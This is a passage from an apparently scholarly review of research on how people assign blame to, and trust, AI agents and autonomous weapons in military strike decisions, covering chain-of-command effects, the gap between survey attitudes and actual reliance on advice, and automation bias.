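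Malle and colleagues suggest that people are less inclined to see an AI agent as part of a social structure. A pilot belongs to a chain of command that expects the strike to go ahead. The commander shares responsibility if the pilot launches, but cancelling looks like the pilot's own decision. Military doctrine encourages this view. The Australian doctrine quoted by Hepworth and colleagues treats responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander *has*. When people place a machine outside this structure, they don't blame it less for following an order or more for departing from one.

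Changing the orders in the story would test the explanation directly. If the commander had told the pilot to hold fire, people should blame the pilot more for launching than for cancelling. If the story made clear that the AI agent reported to the same commander and had received the same order, blame for the agent should become more like blame for the pilot. If neither change had any effect, that would count against the explanation.

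Another possibility is that many participants did not know how to blame a machine. Only 72% felt comfortable making moral judgments about the AI agent, and only 51% about the autonomous drone. Excluding the others would mean comparing the pilot with machines judged by a different mix of people, but including them would add answers that may mean little and could hide a real difference in blame between launching and cancelling.

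*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments with a representative sample of the US public. The experiments vary a drone's autonomy and measure how much people blame its operators when a mistake kills civilians. They bear on how much responsibility people think the operator keeps, but they do not test the chain-of-command explanation, which is about launching and cancelling.

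People do not always judge machines more leniently than they judge humans. Gall and Stanton cite one study in which participants held an autonomous vehicle less responsible for an accident than a human driver, and another in which they judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than one caused by a human. Participants who worked with an agent themselves blamed it more when it had a higher rank, at least if it looked human.

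If superiors judge as Malle's participants did, a reviewer who vetoes a strike takes a personal risk that a reviewer who approves it does not. An officer might then approve a recommendation they distrust. Finding out whether superiors do judge this way would require a study of commanders or of disciplinary decisions.

### What people say and what they do when advised

None of these surveys recorded what anyone did with an agent's advice. Lushenko defines trust as a decision to use a technology, but his survey collected ratings. He writes that his results contradict scholars who claim that service members uncritically defer to machines, but ratings cannot contradict that claim because it is about behaviour.

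The best evidence on the gap between attitudes and behaviour comes from studies that recorded both in the same people. Dzindolet's students neglected automated aids that they had rated favourably, while cadets in the three-month course followed a robot about as often as a human adviser, although some doubted that it could give moral advice. People can therefore rely on a machine either less or more than their survey answers suggest, so a fixed adjustment to survey scores cannot correct for the gap.

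The West Point experiment comes closest to connecting the surveys with behaviour. Its cadets gave more weight to an adviser described as extensively tested, although it was no more accurate, much as the war college officers gave higher ratings to systems described as precise. Favourable descriptions seem to raise both stated trust and compliance.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with aids whose accuracy was constantly very high than with aids whose accuracy varied. Officers may therefore be least likely to catch the rare mistakes of the systems they say they would trust most.

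Comparing one group's attitudes with another group's behaviour is not a sound way to measure the gap between the two, because the groups and their tasks differed. Most of the war college officers were between 36 and 55, and they rated technologies in an imaginary war. The West Point cadets were students, and their task was to identify aircraft. The reserve cadets trained at other universities, and nobody tested how they responded to advice. Even the two Australian samples, which came from the same academy, answered different questions more than five years apart. The refusal of some trainees to serve beside an autonomous weapon in 2019 does little to explain why others gave no detectable weight to captions on a gunner's screen in 2024.

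Stated trust probably predicts some decisions better than others. A colonel who reads a description of a new system and recommends whether to buy it is doing something quite similar to the conjoint task, unlike a lieutenant who has ten seconds to veto a missile launch. Researchers could measure the difference by having the same officers rate a system from its description, work with it for several days, and then face a few planted errors.
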